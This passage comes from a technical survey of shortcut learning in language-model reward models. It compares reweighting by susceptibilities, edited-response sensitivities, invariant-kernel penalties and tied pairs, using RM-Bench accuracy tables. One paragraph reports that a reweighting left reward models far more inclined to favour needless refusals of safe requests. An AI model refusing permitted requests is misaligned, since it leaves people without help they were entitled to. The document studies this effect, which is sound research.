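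Wang and colleagues instead use a trained model to calculate fixed weights for the training pairs. They sample many slightly altered copies of the model's parameters and record how the losses vary together. If the copies that fit a training pair better also do better on Hard pairs, more weight on that pair should improve Hard accuracy. This predicted response is called a susceptibility. They solve for the smallest change in weights that should raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard pairs, then retrain. One version sets a target for each of the three difficulty levels, and another sets fifteen targets, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas.

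| Method and model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited responses, Qwen3-4B | 91.3 → 91.1 | 74.4 → 78.2 | 41.3 → 50.0 | 63.5 → 66.1 |
| Edited responses, Qwen3-8B | 90.3 → 90.4 | 76.6 → 78.0 | 49.8 → 54.4 | 67.9 → 68.0 |
| Susceptibilities, 3 targets, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 77.4 → 76.0 |
| Susceptibilities, 15 targets, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 82.0 | 70.6 → 71.2 | 42.4 → 52.6 | 77.4 → 73.1 |

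In a linear reward model, style has no effect on Normal pairs, and a smaller style weight lowers Easy accuracy and raises Hard accuracy. The three-target result is close to this pattern: Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points, Normal accuracy fell by 1.5, and Hard accuracy rose by 14.2. The method reduced the style weight and left the models' judgement of quality about the same. With edited responses, Normal accuracy rose and Easy accuracy hardly changed, so the models must also have become better at judging quality.

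A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose the score gap is the sum of a normally distributed quality part and a style part of fixed size, which raises the gap on Easy pairs and lowers it on Hard ones. The accuracies then imply that the style part shrank relative to the spread of the quality part, but that no method removed it. The reduction was about 65% with three susceptibility targets and 37% with fifteen, but only 15% and 8% with edited responses.

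Scoring the edited responses increased training compute by 12% to 13%, and someone had to write editing rules for chat, mathematics and code. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each target required a full retraining. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets, so the gains may be smaller on a benchmark they had not used.

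As a side effect, the three-target weights reduced Easy accuracy on safe requests that a model should answer from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data, in which the rejected response was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, presumably because they reward length, but they also teach a reward model not to favour needless refusals. When Wang and colleagues reset their weights to 1 and retrained, the fall shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard pairs was slightly larger than before.

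This is direct evidence that a small group of comparisons can control one aspect of a reward model's behaviour. It also illustrates why a shortcut is hard to remove when the same pairs carry useful information. Weights based on length alone did far worse than weights based on the susceptibilities, with a much larger loss on RewardBench 2.

The weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B also raised Hard accuracy in other sizes of Gemma 2, by 16.0 points in the 2B model and 13.6 points in the 27B model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they raised it by only 2.8 points. The shortcut therefore seems to depend largely on the data within one model family. The weak transfer to Llama suggests that the pretrained features matter too, as we would expect from the theory of fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks.

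### When the shortcut forms

In experiments with Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues also varied when they measured sensitivity to the edits. The standard model scored 41.3% on Hard pairs. Accuracy fell to 38.5% when they computed sensitivities once before training, and to 40.2% when they computed them once after a short warm-up. It rose to between 44.1% and 48.4% when they recomputed sensitivities at intervals, and to 50.0% when they recomputed them at every step. Reducing the weight of some pairs is therefore not enough to help, and the choice of pairs has to be updated as the model learns.

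Liu and colleagues conclude that reliance on shortcuts emerges during training. We would expect this if the network's features were turning towards the shortcut, but a change in the head alone would have the same effect. Before training, the new head has learned nothing about preferences, so the way its output changes after edits is weak evidence of what the model will later rely on.

The result after warm-up doesn't contradict the linear theory. The theory predicts that a shortcut's share of the score is largest in the earliest steps, but also that the absolute weight on length rises for some time before it falls, and the method measures absolute changes in score. The experiment doesn't settle whether the predicted order of learning is right, because neither it nor the other studies here compared early changes in scores with the average feature difference.

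### Penalties and tied pairs

A different approach is to change the loss. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, begin with a group-invariant kernel, a measure of similarity that stays the same when someone applies shortcut edits such as lengthening a response or changing its tone. It averages an ordinary kernel over all such edits, which is too expensive to compute exactly. The practical version measures chosen shortcut features and uses

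K_inv = Σⱼ αⱼ exp( −(difference in shortcut feature j)² / ωⱼ² )

where the weights αⱼ sum to 1 and ωⱼ sets the scale for each feature. K_inv is close to 1 when the two responses in a pair have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ a lot. This is not the tangent kernel, and a benefit from using it is no evidence for or against alignment.

The training loss subtracts λ₁K_inv from the score gap, so pairs with matching shortcut features need a larger gap to reach the same loss. With λ₁ = 1 and equal scores, a fully matched pair has a gradient weight of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for a pair with very different shortcut features. Training therefore relies more on comparisons that the shortcut can't explain.

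A second term penalises any correlation between scores and shortcut features within a batch. This can overcorrect when the correlation is partly legitimate. If the responses in a batch followed the quality-and-length example, a score with no correlation to length would need a length weight of −0.2 for every unit of weight on quality. Because people in that example value only quality, the negative length weight would reduce accuracy from 100% to 87%. The bias against wordy answers that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models could have a similar cause, though they didn't trace it to a particular training method.

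Ye and colleagues report that their reward models were more accurate than earlier ones on several datasets unlike the training data, and that the policies trained afterwards relied less on shortcuts. The method can treat several shortcuts at once, but developers have to name each one in advance and supply a measure of it, such as a word count or a judgement by another language model.

Developers can also add tied pairs, in which two responses are equally good but differ in a shortcut feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) derives how much each tie reduces reliance on shortcuts in log-linear policies, then selects the most useful ties. In log-linear policies, large language models and other neural networks, the selected ties reduced this reliance as much as random ties did, but fewer were needed.

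The linear theory explains why ties work. A tie adds nothing to the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, but it penalises any score gap that the shortcut produces. In the example with a noisy measure of quality, the least-squares weight on length was 0.11. Adding one tie for every ordinary pair, with the same spread in length and no difference in measured quality, would lower it to 0.05. The success of ties and reweighting fits the prediction that shortcuts persist until the comparisons change.

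### Explanations without kernel alignment

A reward model can learn a shortcut because the labels are biased. If raters prefer longer or more flattering responses, a model that fits their choices perfectly will reproduce that preference. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests reliance on such a signal by adding a sycophantic phrase to part of HelpSteer3, so that the phrase becomes a strong but unreliable guide to the preferred response. The standard Bradley–Terry model generally had the lowest accuracy of the methods compared, especially when much of the data contained the phrase. Because the shortcut was deliberately put into the data, the result can be explained without any change in the kernel.

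Random label errors favour no particular feature, so they explain shortcuts less well than they explain the fall in accuracy that Verhoeven and colleagues saw after the first epoch.

Choices may also not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues prove that training then finds the closest preference probabilities that the model can represent. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in these probabilities was 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 when choices followed the model. The learned scores approached the same target in both cases because the simulation was designed that way. With real raters, the best-fitting scores could be ones that nobody would endorse.

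Thin coverage in the training data accounts well for the gibberish and for part of the loss between datasets. Confounding in data collection accounts for the memorised model identities and recruitment waves. If one language model writes better answers and also uses more headings, comparing its responses with a weaker model's can't show whether people liked the better answers or the headings. Collecting more comparisons in the same way would repeat the confounding.

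A linear head on frozen features can have all of these problems. Even in the linear theory, a one-layer model has the same early bias towards length as a deep one, and networks of every depth end training with the same ranking. Finding a shortcut in a trained reward model is therefore not evidence that its kernel aligned with the shortcut.

The interventions don't rule out alignment either. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reweighted the training pairs and then trained the language model as well as the head, so the reweighting may have worked partly by changing which features the model learned. To isolate the effect of feature learning, researchers could train two reward models on the same pairs, one with frozen features and one with trainable features, and compare their Easy and Hard accuracy at equal Normal accuracy. If feature learning strengthens shortcuts, the gap between Easy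 and Hard accuracy should be wider in the model with trainable features.
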